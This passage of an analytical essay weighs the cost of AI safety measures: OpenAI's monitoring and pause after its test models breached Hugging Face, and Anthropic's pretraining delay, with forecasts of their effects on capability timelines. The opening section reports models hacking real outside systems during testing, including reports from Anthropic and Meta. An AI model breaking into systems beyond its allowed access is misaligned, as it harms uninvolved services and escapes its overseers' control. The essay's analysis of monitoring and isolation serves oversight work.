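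But OpenAI now has to pay for monitoring anyway, because it requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. Waiting saved only the cost of monitoring before July, and OpenAI then had to pay for the pause as well.

It is less certain that earlier monitoring would have prevented the incident. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. But the company had learned from the incident how to detect such behaviour better, so the result may overstate what a monitor could have caught in early July. An alert also helps only if staff act on it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that a security tool flagged suspicious activity on June 27, but the staff on call decided the test didn't need to stop.

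A single incident can show that poor isolation sometimes causes large losses, but not how often. Laboratories that skip the same safeguard without trouble are unlikely to publish a report about it. Suppose the whole response took the equivalent of five weeks of OpenAI's research. Monitoring that takes half a week a year would then make up for the time it takes if it prevented one such incident every ten years. After the breach, Anthropic and Meta both said that their models had also hacked real systems during testing, so such incidents may well happen more often than that.

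This calculation includes only OpenAI's own research. Hugging Face and several other services also had to deal with intrusions they had done nothing to provoke, and a developer that ignores such harm will spend too little on isolation. Weak isolation was therefore probably the worse choice for OpenAI, and more clearly so when the harm to others is counted.

### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic slowed down without an incident of this kind forcing it to. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on November 30, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model. The delay is at least six weeks, from November to January, and its main purpose is to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the learned numbers that somebody could steal and use to run a copy. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training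 delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic is willing to extend the delay.

Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better filters against misuse, but its existing products stay on sale. After training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research into making AI more capable. Amodei called this rule an experiment. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from its frontier teams to other projects, including work on alignment.

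Unlike an oracle design or a box, these steps don't limit what a finished model can do. Leike would count the delays as a time-to-deployment tax and the reassigned staff mostly as a development tax.

Amodei considers six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects a much smaller effect on the technology itself. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that the pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or 5 to 7 per cent of the six weeks, though the group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect.

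The estimate is so low because Anthropic can keep running small experiments during the delay, and the January training run can use whatever methods its researchers have found by then. Later models may therefore be delayed by less than that run.

The wait before using each new model for research has a larger estimated effect because it recurs. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to calculate how long this would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI). The table gives their results and Lifland's, assuming that companies follow the rule and that AI increasingly speeds up its own development.

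| Restriction | What it postpones | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining starts at least 6 weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | AI that fully automates AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | AI that automates nearly all office work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
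| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait | AI that fully automates AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |

A company that has to wait can keep using its previous model, which is only slightly worse. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström supposes that six more generations of Claude would come before AI reaches the most dangerous levels. If all research stopped for 14 days after each generation, the total delay would be 84 days. Gould and Bostock's figure of 37 days is less than half of that.

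The estimates in the table aren't independent, because they all rely on the AI Futures Project's modelling. They also measure only time, so the two or three days don't reflect how much better Anthropic's security and alignment will be after six weeks of extra work. If that work succeeds, a short delay to dangerous capabilities could still prevent a great deal of harm. Häggström nevertheless regards the 14-day rule as hopelessly inadequate, and Lifland would prefer to stop AI research and development as soon as possible while governments negotiate a slowdown.

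If the low estimate is right, the delay also hardly reduces Anthropic's chance of winning the race. In Gan's model of three evenly matched laboratories, falling six weeks behind lowers a laboratory's chance of winning from 33 to 31 per cent, and falling two or three days behind lowers it by less than a fifth of a percentage point. The commercial loss could be larger than either of these reductions, because customers choose among the products on sale and Anthropic is also withholding new ones.

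Anthropic's shares rose by about 8 per cent in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to a Reuters report cited in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026). This suggests investors didn't think the company had given up its position. But one morning's rise is weak evidence, because the company had been on the stock market for less than two weeks and its share price had fallen below its initial level the week before.

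Amodei argues that caution can help a company compete. He says many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. According to him, those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This benefit would offset part of the tax, but the only evidence for it is Amodei's own account. He also says Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission, but he doesn't say how much.

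The pause may not even set Anthropic back. In the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one reader asks whether Anthropic has just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent these weeks on their later training anyway. Another replies that an insider would probably expose such a deception. A third notes that Anthropic moved researchers to safety work, which is harder to explain as part of a normal cycle.

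### Slowing down under competition

In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies state that each company is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" its progress. OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed anyway, so the pressure doesn't make restraint impossible, but it may still limit how much a company slows. Both companies kept some research going, and neither has said it would stop permanently while its rivals continued.

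The two cases can't show what happens when one developer restricts itself and its competitors don't. Anthropic had already temporarily changed its pace by early September, soon after OpenAI's pause. One of StanislavKrym's readers suggests that OpenAI's safety problems in the autumn set it back by about as much as Anthropic's new delay. If the leaders lose similar amounts of time, their relative positions hardly change, much as they would under a rule that slowed them both.

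That balance would be accidental, and neither company could count on it next time. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit for AI standards, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of one-off decisions. A rival currently cannot confirm that an announced delay is real, so it has little reason to slow down in return.
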